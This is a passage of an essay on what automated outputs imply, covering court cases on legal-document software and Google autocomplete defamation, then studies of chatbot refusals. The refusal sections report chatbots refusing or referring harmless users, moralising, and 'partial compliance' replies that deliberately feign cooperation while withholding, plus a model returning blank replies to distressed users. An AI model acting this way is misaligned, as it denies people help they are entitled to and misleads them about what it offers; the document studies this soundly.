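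*In Re Jayson Reynoso* (Fletcher, 2007) describes bankruptcy software that also made legal choices for its customers. Frankfort Digital Services ran a website advertised as an "expert system" that "knows the law". In 2002 Jayson Reynoso paid $219 for 60 days' use and typed in his debts, income and property. The software returned a complete set of bankruptcy forms. It had sorted his information into the forms and selected his *exemptions*, the legal rules that let a bankrupt person keep certain property. Reynoso testified that he had not typed in the section of California law that appeared on his form.

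The software also generated a statement for Reynoso to sign under penalty of perjury. In it he declared that he had prepared the documents himself and that "no one gave me legal advice". An official at his first meeting with creditors noticed mistakes in the forms and asked how he had prepared them, and Reynoso mentioned the website.

The appeals court upheld the finding that Frankfort had practised law without a licence. Judge Fletcher cited an earlier bankruptcy ruling that choosing an exemption for a debtor requires legal judgement, even if the preparer does it "with no explanation". That earlier ruling directly covers implied advice, since the preparer need not say anything. A filled-in exemption also resembles a default, which people tend to take as a recommendation.

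Fletcher based her ruling on selection together with other features, including the website's claims of expertise and its tips on legal loopholes. She expressly left open whether "software alone" could practise law. Frankfort had to refund its customers in Northern California, and the court permanently banned it from preparing bankruptcy petitions there. The disclaimers it had written for its customers did not help it, and the bankruptcy court treated its failure to disclose its role as deceptive.

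The document company LegalZoom faced a similar argument in Missouri. Midpage's *Janson v. LegalZoom.com, Inc* describes how the company offered blank forms but also advertised a service with the words "we'll prepare your legal documents". Customers answered a questionnaire in which earlier answers determined later questions. Software then filled in a template, and employees checked the result.

In *Janson v. Legalzoom.com, Inc*, Judge Laughrey (2011) refused to end the case in LegalZoom's favour. *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice* (2011), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court as seeing "little or no difference" between LegalZoom's service and a lawyer who questions a client and prepares a document from the answers. The comparison doesn't depend on LegalZoom having told its customers anything, so it covers implied advice too. But the judge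 left open a factual question about the company's role, so the ruling was not a final finding that LegalZoom had broken the law. LexPlug's *Janson v. LegalZoom. Com, Inc* nevertheless summarises it as a general rule.

A later case lacked the fee and the boasts of expertise that had complicated earlier ones. Conventus Law reports that a court applying Maryland law considered free bankruptcy software from a nonprofit called Upsolve, which had filled in the statute that let a woman keep her household goods. The court found that the federal rules for paid bankruptcy preparers did not apply because Upsolve charged nothing, but it still held that the software's work amounted to the unauthorised practice of law.

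### Blank forms and legal judgement

These courts mostly treated it as legal advice to use a customer's own facts to choose her document or its contents. The clearest statement is in an advisory opinion published by the Supreme Court of Ohio, which concludes that "legal advice is inherently given" when an online service selects a form, or the clauses in one, based on a customer's answers.

Like the European test for medical chatbots, the Ohio position distinguishes a document that depends on the customer's answers from one that is the same for everyone. This makes it a closer match to what customers can infer than a list of forbidden words would be.

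But the Ohio test may be too broad. Software that removes the section on children when a customer says she has none has also selected the contents of a document, though she could have done this herself and learns nothing from it. Choosing an exemption is different because the customer usually doesn't know which exemptions exist. A narrower test could count only choices that depend on legal knowledge the customer lacks, but a court would have to decide that for every question in the program.

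### People who cannot get a lawyer

Strict rules hurt people who can't afford legal help. The National Center for State Courts' *Safe Harbor National Scan* warns that unclear limits on court staff can lead people to miss deadlines and file the wrong forms. Greacen cites a 2017 study in which only 14% of people with incomes up to 125% of the poverty level got the legal help they needed. He knows of no lawsuit over incorrect information from a court self-help centre, although such centres have served millions.

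Avoiding every implied recommendation would make this worse. A clerk could give the locked-out tenant every housing form in the building and let her choose. She would learn nothing about the clerk's opinion, but she might spend another night outside working out which form to use. Maryland instead lets its court self-help services give legal advice. Greacen found the advice useful to the people who received it, but could not reconcile it with the court's duty to be impartial.

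Sometimes a court must provide a form even though it helps one side. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a father sentenced to jail for not paying child support. Greacen explains that the trial court violated his rights by not using available safeguards, which included telling him that inability to pay was a defence and giving him a form to present it on. Such a form implies that the defence might apply to whoever receives it, but if courts give it to every parent in the same position, it doesn't imply that the judge believes this father.

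The main legal challenge to the strict rules comes from Upsolve, the nonprofit that made the bankruptcy software. It wanted to train non-lawyers, such as the Reverend John Udo-Okon, to give free advice to New Yorkers whose creditors had sued them. The volunteers would help people complete a one-page tick-box form written by the state's courts. New York's rules forbid giving such advice without a licence, so Upsolve and Udo-Okon sued the state's attorney general in *Upsolve v. James*, arguing that the rules violated their freedom of speech.

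In May 2022 a federal judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing the rules against them. He thought the rules restricted speech because of its content and would probably fail *strict scrutiny*, the most demanding constitutional test. On 9 September 2025 the Second Circuit overturned that order in an opinion by Judge Sullivan. As Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* explains, the court agreed that the rules restrict speech but disagreed that they do so because of its content. It sent the case back for the judge to apply a less demanding test, *intermediate scrutiny*.

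The appeals court thought the rules depend on the "purpose, focus, and circumstance" of legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026). On this reasoning, the rules would probably cover implied advice too, because a volunteer who silently points at a box is helping the same person, for the same purpose and in the same circumstances, as one who says "tick that one".

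Saunders (2025), in *Setback for Justice Advocates in Upsolve Litigation*, regretted that people who can't afford a lawyer would lose this free help. But a coalition that included civil legal services organisations and consumer law experts supported the state, so the dispute isn't simply between lawyers and the poor.

The district court found no First Amendment right to give the advice (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) and dismissed Upsolve's complaint on 5 March 2026. On 30 March, the Supreme Court declined to hear the earlier appeal. Upsolve has appealed again to the Second Circuit, where the Cato Institute (2026) filed a brief supporting it in June. The Manhattan Institute, which also supports Upsolve, argues in its *Amicus Brief* that the important question is whether the state must produce evidence that the advice harms anyone. The Second Circuit does not appear to have published a ruling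 on the second appeal yet.

### Chatbots that draft legal documents

People without lawyers now often get help from chatbots. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of the court documents such people file. The case in the title was pending in a federal court in Illinois in October 2026. It is among the first about whether AI help with legal briefs is unauthorised practice of law, and whether the company that made the AI is liable.

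According to the insurer Nippon Life, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he reminded her that the release she had signed ruled this out. She was dissatisfied with his answer, and the lawsuit concerns the help she allegedly got from ChatGPT instead.

Illinois has a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish thinks it is the obvious law to use against OpenAI, but Nippon Life relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. The court may therefore have to decide whether the older law can apply to a chatbot's maker before it considers what kinds of help count as legal advice.

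A chatbot can imply advice by drafting a document, even if it never recommends filing that document. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a motion to reopen a settled case, and it writes one without comment. She chose the document herself, so she should infer less than the tenant who received form B. But if she believes the chatbot would have warned her about a hopeless motion, she will take its silence as a sign that hers has a chance. A rule that bans chatbots from stating legal opinions but lets them draft on request would not prevent this inference.

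The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states in 2026. A bill that merely bans chatbots from giving "legal advice" would leave courts to decide whether selecting a form is legal advice. Ohio's opinion suggests that it is, whereas Texas exempts software that carries the right notice, whether the software's advice is stated or only implied. A Texas court would still have to decide whether a chatbot's replies qualify for that exemption, which was written in 1999.

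The Canadian province of Saskatchewan deals with selection more openly. Greacen describes guidelines from 2022 that let non-lawyers, including automated services, identify a person's legal problem, find the form she needs and help her complete it. They may not recommend what she should do, and must warn her to consult a lawyer about how the law applies to her. So the province permits advice implied by selection and bans only explicit advice. If the locked-out tenant learns from such a service that she has a claim against her landlord, and gets help completing form B, she hardly needs a recommendation to file it.

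## Search suggestions judged as statements about a person

Google's *autocomplete* suggests ways to finish a search as the user types. It can suggest searches, but it can't state anything about the people named in them. If it adds "fraud" to a businessman's name, the suggestion has no verb and leaves open whether he committed a fraud, suffered one or wrote a book about it. A bank or future employer who sees it may still avoid him. Unlike a patient, who can ask the clinic what it meant, the businessman may never learn that anyone saw the suggestion.

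Courts in several countries have had to decide whether a search suggestion makes a claim about a person. Their rulings help test the objection that Grice's theory doesn't apply to machines because a program doesn't mean anything by its outputs and so can't imply anything.

### A name followed by "fraud"

The best-known ruling is *Google “Autocomplete”*, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) issued on 14 May 2013. The claimants were a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics online and its founder, R.S. In May 2010 he found that when he typed his name, Google suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud). He said that he had nothing to do with Scientology, that he had never committed fraud or been investigated for it, and that none of the search results connected him with either word.

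Two courts in Cologne rejected the claim. The higher court thought an average user would take the suggestions to mean only that earlier users had typed these words together, or that the words appeared somewhere on the web pages Google had found. Since that was true, the court said, R.S. had to tolerate the suggestions. The claimants had submitted a survey of how people understood the suggestions and wanted the court to commission an expert survey, but the judges thought this unnecessary because they counted themselves among the average users.

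The BGH disagreed about what users would understand. It interpreted the suggestions as an unbiased and reasonable member of the public would, regardless of what Google intended. Such a reader may not know the legal definition of fraud but will at least think of someone taking advantage of others in a morally reprehensible way.

The court then explained, much as Grice might have, why a user would connect the suggested words with R.S. Google wants to attract users, so it suggests the words that people have most often searched for together with the name, rather than random ones from the "ocean of data", expecting them to help the next person too. Users have found that such suggestions often help, so they expect a suggested word to have something to do with the name. The BGH therefore held that the suggestions amounted to a claim of a factual link between R.S. and fraud or Scientology. In the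 English version Jordans (2013) reported for the Associated Press in *German court orders changes to Google search hints*, the suggestions "wrongly implied" this link.

The court found that users expect a connection *or at least think one possible*, and then treated the suggestion as a claim that there is one. This step is weak because a user who only thinks a connection possible suspects R.S. but needn't believe that Google has told her anything about him. The BGH didn't rely on a survey either, so neither court had much evidence for its view of the average user.

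But the Cologne reading wouldn't protect R.S. very well even if every user adopted it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 businessmen have committed fraud, and that Google suggests "fraud" for half of those 20 and, because of rumours or jealous rivals, for 5% of the others. The suggestion then appears for 10 guilty men and 49 innocent ones, so a man with this suggestion has about a 17% chance of being guilty, compared with 2% for businessmen in general. A careful user would conclude that he is probably honest, but might still decide to lend money to somebody else.

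The number of earlier searches also depends partly on the suggestions themselves. Cheung, in *Defaming by Suggestion*, describes how Google paired the name of Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, with "escort" and "prostitute". Some people who saw these words had never heard the rumour. If they clicked out of curiosity, they may have added to the count of searches that kept the words in the list of suggestions. It would then be true that many people had searched for the rumour, but partly because Google had suggested it.

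### A duty to act after a complaint

The BGH attributed the claim about R.S. to Google, because Google's program had combined the words and offered them to users. Google therefore couldn't rely on the legal protection for companies that only store or pass on other people's content. Austria's Supreme Court, OGH (2016), later also held that suggestions are the search engine operator's own content and that the operator is responsible for the algorithm it developed.

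But the German court did not make Google liable for every harmful suggestion. It did not fault Google for developing the software, and it pointed out that defamatory combinations arise only because of what users type. Any fault lay in failing to take precautions. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run, so Google generally has to act only once it knows of a violation. If someone reports an unlawful suggestion about himself, Google must prevent such violations in future.

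The BGH sent the case back to the Cologne appeal court, which applied this rule and reached a different result for each word. *Google Obliged to Delete “Autocomplete” Entries* (Raab, 2014) explains that R.S. had asked Google to delete "Scientology" on 4 May 2010. Google answered nine days later that the suggestions were automatic and that it couldn't meet individual requests. In April 2014 the court therefore ordered Google not to suggest the word again. It made no order about "fraud", because Google had removed that word quickly. The court awarded R.S. no compensation because it did not think Google was seriously at fault.

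Deleting the suggestion does stop new users from drawing the inference. They won't wonder why "fraud" is missing after R.S.'s name because, unlike the patient hoping for "all clear", they had no reason to expect it. But deletion comes too late for anyone who has already seen the suggestion.

Claimants don't always win under German law. In *OLG Frankfurt* (2023), another appeal court refused an injunction over Google's autocomplete.

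### Hong Kong and Australia

In August 2014 a Hong Kong judge, Marlene Ng, allowed the businessman Albert Yeung to continue a defamation case against Google over search suggestions that linked his name to triads (Chinese criminal gangs). Because Google is an American company, Yeung first had to show a "good arguable case" against it, so Ng did not decide whether Google had defamed him.

Ng was not convinced by Google's argument that autocomplete was a neutral tool which needed no human input. According to Cheung, Ng pointed out that Google had made 516 improvements to its search in one year and sometimes edited results by hand. In a second decision that October, *Dr Yeung, Sau Shing Albert v Google Inc* (Hong Kong Court of First Instance, 2014), Ng added that the software does more than repeat old searches, since it also measures their popularity, combines them with material from the web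 and reduces all this to a few keywords. She nevertheless gave Google permission to appeal, because courts in other countries had reached conflicting conclusions.

The case is weak evidence of what readers inferred, because at that stage Google did not dispute that the words were defamatory, and the only readers Yeung could identify were people working for him who had run the searches. Ng thought a court might infer from his fame that other people had seen the suggestions too.

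The High Court of Australia's *Trkulja v Google LLC* (2018) discusses readers in more detail. When users typed most of Michael Trkulja's name, Google suggested phrases such as "michael trkulja criminal" and "michael trkulja underworld". Searches for Melbourne criminals also returned his photograph among those of convicted murderers. He sued, and Google asked the courts to dismiss the case without a trial.

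An appeal court in the state of Victoria agreed with Google. It thought users would realise from the speed and scale of a search that no person had selected the results. It also thought they would notice that searches for criminals had returned a tram and Marlon Brando as the Godfather, and so would not assume that everyone shown was a criminal.

The High Court thought this reader was too careful. The ordinary reasonable person looks at results casually, is "prone to a degree of loose thinking" and draws damaging implications more freely than a lawyer would. She assumes the results have some connection with what she searched for. If she recognises some of the faces as those of notorious criminals and doesn't recognise Trkulja's, a jury could find that she would take him for a criminal too. The court added that people differ in how well they understand search engines, and that evidence about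 this might matter at trial. LSJ's *Googling defamation law* notes that the court did not decide whether Google was legally the publisher of its results.

The judges contrasted these results with the advertisements in an earlier Australian case. Google had labelled those "Sponsored Links" and shown each advertiser's web address, so users could tell that the claims came from somebody else. Autocomplete suggestions don't name another source. A similar label might stop readers from thinking Google was vouching for a suggestion, but they could still wonder why so many people connected Trkulja with crime.

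Suing can also affect what Google suggests. Trkulja had already won one defamation case against the company, and by the time of his second, its suggestions for his name included "michael trkulja v google" and "michael trkulja lawyer".

### Can a program imply anything?

Grice treated implicature as part of what a speaker means, and he thought meaning something requires intentions. Bianchi (2013), in *Writing letters in the age of Grice*, therefore holds that conclusions the speaker did not intend are not implicatures. Autocomplete has no intentions, and presumably nobody at Google had thought about R.S. On this view, users inferred from the word on the screen that he was a fraudster without anyone implying it, as they might infer a fire from a smoke alarm.

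Some judges have reasoned similarly. Cheung describes a 2009 English case in which a search result linked a distance-learning provider to the word "scam". Justice Eady held that Google was not the publisher because it lacked the necessary mental element, since no human took part in the search. WILMap's *Bleyer v. Google Inc. [2014] NSWSC 897* (2014) summarises a case about ordinary search results in which a New South Wales court followed him and held that Google was not a publisher, at least before it received a complaint.

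One reply is that implicature depends less on intentions than this objection assumes. In *Speaker Meaning, What is Said, and What is Implicated*, Saul (2002) imagines a philosopher writing a reference for Fred, who is bad at philosophy and steals things. The letter says only that Fred is a good typist, and the philosopher expects the hiring committee to infer that they should not hire him. But Fred has applied for a job as a typist, so the letter tells his prospective employers what they want to know. The philosopher meant that they should not hire Fred but failed to imply it, because they did not need to assume it to make sense of the letter.

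Saul gets this result from Grice's own conditions. A speaker implies something only if:

1. the audience presumes that he is cooperating;
2. the audience must suppose that he thinks it, because otherwise his words would not fit that presumption;
3. he thinks the audience can work this out.

On this *normative* reading, an implicature depends partly on what the audience is entitled to assume, whatever the speaker meant. Autocomplete meets the first condition fairly well, since the BGH found that users expect helpful suggestions. The Victorian judges thought, in effect, that users would stop expecting this once they saw the tram.

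The second condition is harder to meet. A user who knows how autocomplete works can explain "fraud" by supposing that many people have searched for it, without supposing that Google thinks R.S. is a fraudster. So she is entitled to conclude that people associate him with fraud, which is closer to the Cologne court's view than to the BGH's.

The third condition requires a speaker who has thoughts about his audience, and the program has none. Saul also quotes a shorter definition from Grice that leaves this condition out. Under that definition, an implicature is whatever people must assume the speaker thinks, and Saul observes that speakers might not control such implicatures or even be aware of them. A program comes closer to meeting this definition, especially when users treat it as having thoughts, as some participants did with the bots in reference games. But the objection still applies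 when users know that the program has no thoughts, because they don't have to assume that it thinks anything.

Under this view, Google would be responsible for what a reasonable user had to assume, while a user who inferred "he did it" from "people search for this" would be responsible for that inference. A deployer could reduce its share of responsibility by explaining clearly where its outputs come from.

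### The company as the speaker

Another reply is that implicature does need a speaker with intentions, but the speaker is the company. This works well when the company wrote the outputs. The clinic's managers chose the words "please come in", decided when staff should say them and could easily have foreseen what patients would think. If a recording plays the words, the managers still have the intentions that the machine lacks. The same is true of OpenAI's alerts to parents.

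It works less well for autocomplete, because Google's engineers wrote a procedure for choosing words and never saw "fraud" next to R.S.'s name. Primerus, a network of law firms, says the Hong Kong court found it arguable that Google intends to publish anything its system produces. But Google can intend to publish something without meaning it, just as a newsagent intends to sell every paper in the shop without meaning what is printed in them.

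The law can ignore this difference because it doesn't need a speaker in Grice's sense. Ng held that intentionally helping to convey the material makes someone a publisher, "not knowledge of the defamatory content or any intent to defame".

Cheung explains that under Hong Kong law, a primary publisher, such as an author, can't escape liability for defamation by pleading that it didn't know what the material contained. If Google were treated as an author, it might have to switch autocomplete off. A secondary publisher, such as a library, can escape liability by proving that it neither knew of the defamatory content nor had reason to. Cheung thinks Google does more than a library but less than an author, and prefers to hold it liable if it fails to act on a substantial complaint.

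### What matters to the person named

R.S. might reply that this argument doesn't matter to him, because if a bank refuses him a loan, he loses the same amount of money whether Google implied that he was a fraudster or the bank merely inferred it. The BGH and the High Court of Australia likewise judged meaning by what an ordinary reader would understand. The Australian test even uses the most damaging meaning that ordinary reasonable people could find in the words.

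This approach protects the person named, but it could make a company responsible for readers' prejudices. The word "reasonable" is supposed to prevent that, but it is hard to apply without knowing what readers think. The Cologne judges and the BGH both considered reasonable users and came to opposite conclusions.

Even if the objection is right, Google may still be responsible. A factory owner may have to pay for washing ruined by smoke, even though the smoke doesn't mean anything. Google would likewise be liable for causing harm rather than for making a false statement, and a court would ask whether it had taken reasonable care. The BGH's rule about complaints is close to this, although the court also called the suggestions Google's own content.

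A complaint also changes the answer to the objection. Grice's speaker is at least willing to let the audience reach its conclusion. Before R.S. wrote to Google, probably nobody there knew that users might draw one. Once an employee had read his email and left "Scientology" on the menu, somebody did know, and the company's position was much closer to that of the clinic's experienced receptionist.

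Courts that disagree about intentions therefore often reach similar rules. Germany requires action after notice, the New South Wales court protected Google "at least" until notice, and in Hong Kong a secondary publisher loses its defence once it knows. Cheung notes that even in England, the Court of Appeal later thought a complaint could make Google a publisher of the blogs it hosted. The objection matters most for harm done before anyone complains, when it is hard to find a person who meant or even tolerated the claim.

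If a colleague answers a question about R.S. with the single word "fraud", we can ask her whether she means that he committed fraud or that he investigates it. That question has no answer for an autocomplete suggestion, because nobody had either meaning in mind. The same ambiguity arose when searches for Melbourne's underworld returned a photograph of a former Chief Commissioner of Police, whose connection with crime was through police work.

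## Chatbots that refuse or refer

Autocomplete can offer only a few words, whereas a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude can write about almost anything. Its developer trains it to decline certain requests or to send the user to a professional. This is a much smaller restriction than the clinic's two sentences because the chatbot can still answer everything else, which also makes a refusal stand out. Someone who has had two hundred answers this month and then reads "I can't help with that" will look for the reason in what she has just typed.

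Unlike the clinic's patient, who didn't know her own test result, the user already knows whether she meant any harm. From the refusal, she learns how the software classified her. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of requests are harmful, and that a chatbot refuses 80% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses 80 harmful ones and 99 harmless ones, so more than half of the people it turns away have done nothing wrong but get the same reply as the others.

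### Why a refusal stings

Linguists use the idea of *face* to explain why refusals are uncomfortable. Face is the self-image that people claim in front of others and want others to respect. The sociologist Erving Goffman described how people protect it, and Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson made it the basis of a theory of politeness. They distinguished *positive face*, the wish to have one's self-image valued, from *negative face*, the wish to act without interference.

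A refusal threatens both the positive and the negative face of the person asking. If a woman asks her neighbour to look after her dog for a weekend and he says no, he disappoints her expectation that he would help, and she has to change her plans. So he will probably soften the refusal. He might apologise or say that he is hopeless with dogs, which protects her face but does some damage to his own. He might also say only "We're away that weekend", an indirect speech act that leaves her to work out that he is refusing. If he says that she shouldn't leave a dog so often, he threatens her positive face again.

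Who gets the blame also depends on the reason given for refusing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified chatbot refusals on this basis. They sent 200 harmful requests in 14 categories to each of 16 models, and the models refused in 77% of the 3,200 responses. The table shows the reasons the models gave, with invented examples.

| Reason given | Example | Where the blame falls | Share of refusals |
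|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | "That could seriously hurt someone" | The user's request | 70% |
| None | "I can't help with that" | Left open | 23% |
| Policy | "My guidelines don't allow it" | The company's rules | 6% |
| Capacity | "I can't open that file" | The chatbot | 1% |

In most refusals, the models therefore blamed the user and did little to soften it. About 90% of refusals were stated outright rather than left for the user to infer, and none contained a hedge. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 they did so in only 0 to 4%. However, the models offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and gave some safer information in 39%.

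A refusal without a reason avoids open criticism, but the user may imagine a reason that is worse than the real one. Older models mostly refused this way. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Users of the newer model have less to guess at because the criticism is explicit.

The chatbots' criticism of requests was often fair, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe. For the same reason, their figures don't measure how often chatbots blame people who asked something innocent. Li and colleagues were more worried about requests involving suicide and self-harm, where roughly 40% of refusals still described the request as wrong. Many people who make these requests already feel ashamed, and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude towards them.

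### When a helpline sounds like a diagnosis

Some refusals that look kind may be harder to take than criticism. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a tutorial on paralysing someone with a knife. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused, then encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts about harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such advice can imply that the user is mentally ill and may provoke them as much as open disapproval would.

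The word "if" means the sentence doesn't literally claim anything about the user. But giving advice implies there is some reason to follow it, and people don't usually mention a condition unless they think it might hold. Chatbots don't end pasta recipes, for example, by advising readers to see a psychiatrist if they want to hurt people. So a novelist who had asked about the knife for a murder scene would conclude that the chatbot had taken her for a possible attacker.

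Helpline numbers don't always have this effect. Many newspapers print one under every article about suicide, and readers don't conclude that the editor is worried about them, because every reader sees the same number. A chatbot could come close to this by showing the same note to everyone who raises a subject and saying that it does so. The novelist could then infer from the note only that she had mentioned violence.

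Li and colleagues studied what chatbots wrote and did not measure how anyone reacted to it, so their claim that users will feel diagnosed is a prediction, though a plausible one.

### What users took refusals to mean

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who had used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal, so the study can show what some people infer from refusals but not how common those inferences are.

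The users often ignored the literal wording of a refusal and took it as a sign of whether they had done something wrong. One said she felt shame the first time a chatbot told her it couldn't talk about something. Another asked about a ritual use of prayer that mattered to her spiritually, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't break curses for her. She found this insulting because she hadn't asked it to.

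One man told the chatbot that alcohol affects people differently as they age. When he was young he could have a couple of drinks without feeling tired, but now one wore him out. The chatbot answered that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He concluded that it was no longer on his side, and he began to wonder what the company might do with what he had told it. From the discussion of wearables, we might have expected him to worry about his liver instead.

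He also felt that the chatbot was treating him like a child: "I know I can see a doctor. I'm not stupid." His complaint fits the preparatory conditions for advice, since by recommending a doctor, the chatbot implied that seeing one hadn't occurred to him. The claim that offended him wasn't a medical one, and a reviewer looking for medical claims would have found nothing wrong with the reply.

The professionals were somewhat more favourable. Tang and colleagues showed both groups examples of refusals and asked them to rate the psychological effect on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals averaged 4.07, which is about neutral, and users averaged 3.64, though opinions varied much more within each group than between the two. The groups combined rated the long-term effects higher (4.07) than the short-term ones (3.49). Most of the examples came from news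 stories and online complaints, which may have lowered the scores.

Several professionals accepted that a referral could hurt and still recommended it. One thought that a person who already felt hopeless would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another compared giving someone only a crisis number to hanging up on them. But they distrusted what a chatbot might say if it continued the conversation, and one could see no safer default than sending people to a human. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had been right. He added that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

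The same referral was of little use to others. One woman was afraid to call 988, the American crisis line, because a call could bring the police to check on her. She also has a disability, and when a chatbot suggested a walk outside, she took it as a sign that nobody had thought of people like her. The suggestion was probably meant for everyone, so it carried no information about her, but she could still infer something from it about whoever had designed the reply.

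### Refusals that people dislike less

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether the form of a refusal matters. Each of 480 participants put eight questions to chatbots, playing someone with a harmless motive for four of them and a malicious motive for the others. A person asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people with. The chatbot either answered in full or declined in one of four ways:

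- **Direct refusal:** it said that it couldn't answer.
- **Explained refusal:** it also gave a reason.
- **Redirection:** it declined and offered related information.
- **Partial compliance:** it gave general information with no usable detail, and never said that it was declining.

All four did worse than a full answer, and direct refusal did worst. Partial compliance did best of the four, with less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal on ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction. The motive participants were role-playing made almost no difference to their ratings, which depended most on whether the reply matched what they had expected.

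The winning strategy, partial compliance, can mislead users. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague", and say that it creates an illusion of compliance. If a vague answer gives no sign that anything is missing, a user who expects the chatbot to follow Grice's maxim of Quantity will tend to infer that it has nothing more specific to offer. This inference is false, and she may stop looking. An open refusal hurts her feelings but lets her know that she should look elsewhere.

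One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees described gentle refusals, which change the subject in the middle of an otherwise friendly reply, as "camouflaged". She said newcomers might find them easier to take, but she had come to prefer blunt refusals because with those she could tell when she had triggered a rule.

In Nahar, Lee and colleagues' *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), the chatbot refused because it supposedly didn't know the answer. The 599 participants each read 18 replies to general questions about subjects such as health, law and geography. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals. Half of the rest were true and half were false. Some groups also saw a short reason, either that the chatbot couldn't find enough information or that it had found conflicting information.

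With two refusals, giving the reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Explanations seem to help most when refusals are rare. Even then, people remained dissatisfied, and they preferred the false answers to the refusals although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

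Participants rated the answers of a chatbot that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that never did. A careful listener might have expected the refusing chatbot to be more accurate, because a speaker who keeps quiet when she lacks evidence, as Grice's maxim of Quality requires, probably has evidence when she does speak. The participants' ratings were right, since exactly half of the answers were false in every group. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether people would notice a chatbot whose refusals did make its other answers more reliable.

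In both experiments people were happier with the reply that left them worse informed. This matters because developers use people's ratings to decide which replies a model should be trained to give. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on such ratings may learn to reply with a guess instead of "I don't know". For now, the programs that score replies during training don't seem to reward hidden refusals. Zheng and colleagues tested six of these programs, which often ranked partial compliance lowest.

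### Advice to rest

People can also mistake a chatbot's answer for a refusal. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) describes a study at a large campus in Bangalore. With help from local doctors, the researchers wrote conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. In each case, two chatbots reached the same correct diagnosis. One then followed medical guidelines. For the cold, it recommended rest, fluids and steam inhalation, with paracetamol if the fever rose. The other prescribed what many Indian doctors would, such as antibiotics, which do nothing for a cold.

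Of the first 100 participants, 54% mostly preferred the chatbot that over-prescribed. That small majority could be due to chance, but the difference by education was not. Among participants with a degree, 64% preferred the guideline-based chatbot, compared with 28% of the others. Several participants took the advice to rest as a failure to treat the patient. One called the chatbot "too passive", and another thought that being told you don't need medicine sounded like a scam.

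These participants compared the advice with an alternative that the chatbot hadn't mentioned. They expected a prescription, because visits to the doctor usually end with one, so they looked for a reason why they hadn't received one. They concluded that the chatbot was useless or didn't take the illness seriously.

Raghunath and colleagues then added a sentence about the missing treatment. For the cold, the chatbot explained that antibiotics are for bacterial infections. A new group of 100 people compared this version with the same over-prescribing chatbot, and 85% preferred the guideline-based one. The added sentence probably worked for most of them because, unlike the clinic's disclaimer, it gave them another explanation for the choice. Among those it didn't persuade, one man trusted antibiotics from his own experience, and another thought that a good doctor wouldn't need to explain.

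The participants read finished conversations about imaginary patients, so somebody with a real headache might be less tolerant of explanations. They also said whose advice they would accept, which is not quite the same as saying what they believed about the illness.

### The cost of not referring

A developer who acted on all these complaints might make its chatbot refer people less often, but the chatbot could then fail someone who was thinking about suicide. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 25 models respond to people in this situation. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 imaginary conversations and listed what a good reply to each should do. A panel of three models, at least one of which was also among the 25 tested, marked the replies. The researchers had checked the panel's marking against that of clinicians.

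In 35.3% of the conversations where a model had fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one of the actions that clinicians wanted for connecting the user to help, such as naming a particular service. The best model did so in 15.9%. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with missed actions and found that all but 5.5% still offered some route to human help, and that 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. The usual fault was incomplete or generic guidance, which Tang and colleagues' users also complained about.

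Recognising the crisis can be the harder part when the user doesn't announce it. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic tested six leading models using 300 clinician-designed role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers, but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

The worst replies in *DistressBench* were blank. One model, as its provider served it, returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those in which the user grew more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. The filter therefore seems to have been reacting to the wrong thing. A test that counts only harmful output would score the blanks as safe, but a distressed person who gets no answer may well take it as a rejection.

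The models were much better at avoiding moralising, with the median model meeting 98.2% of the criteria. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals over self-harm were judgemental. But they studied people who had asked for something harmful and been refused, while most of the people in Rein and colleagues' conversations were looking for support. Li and colleagues also counted a reply as judgemental if it merely called the request harmful. Models may be judgemental mainly when they refuse, in which case people in crisis who ask for something harmful are the most likely to be judged.

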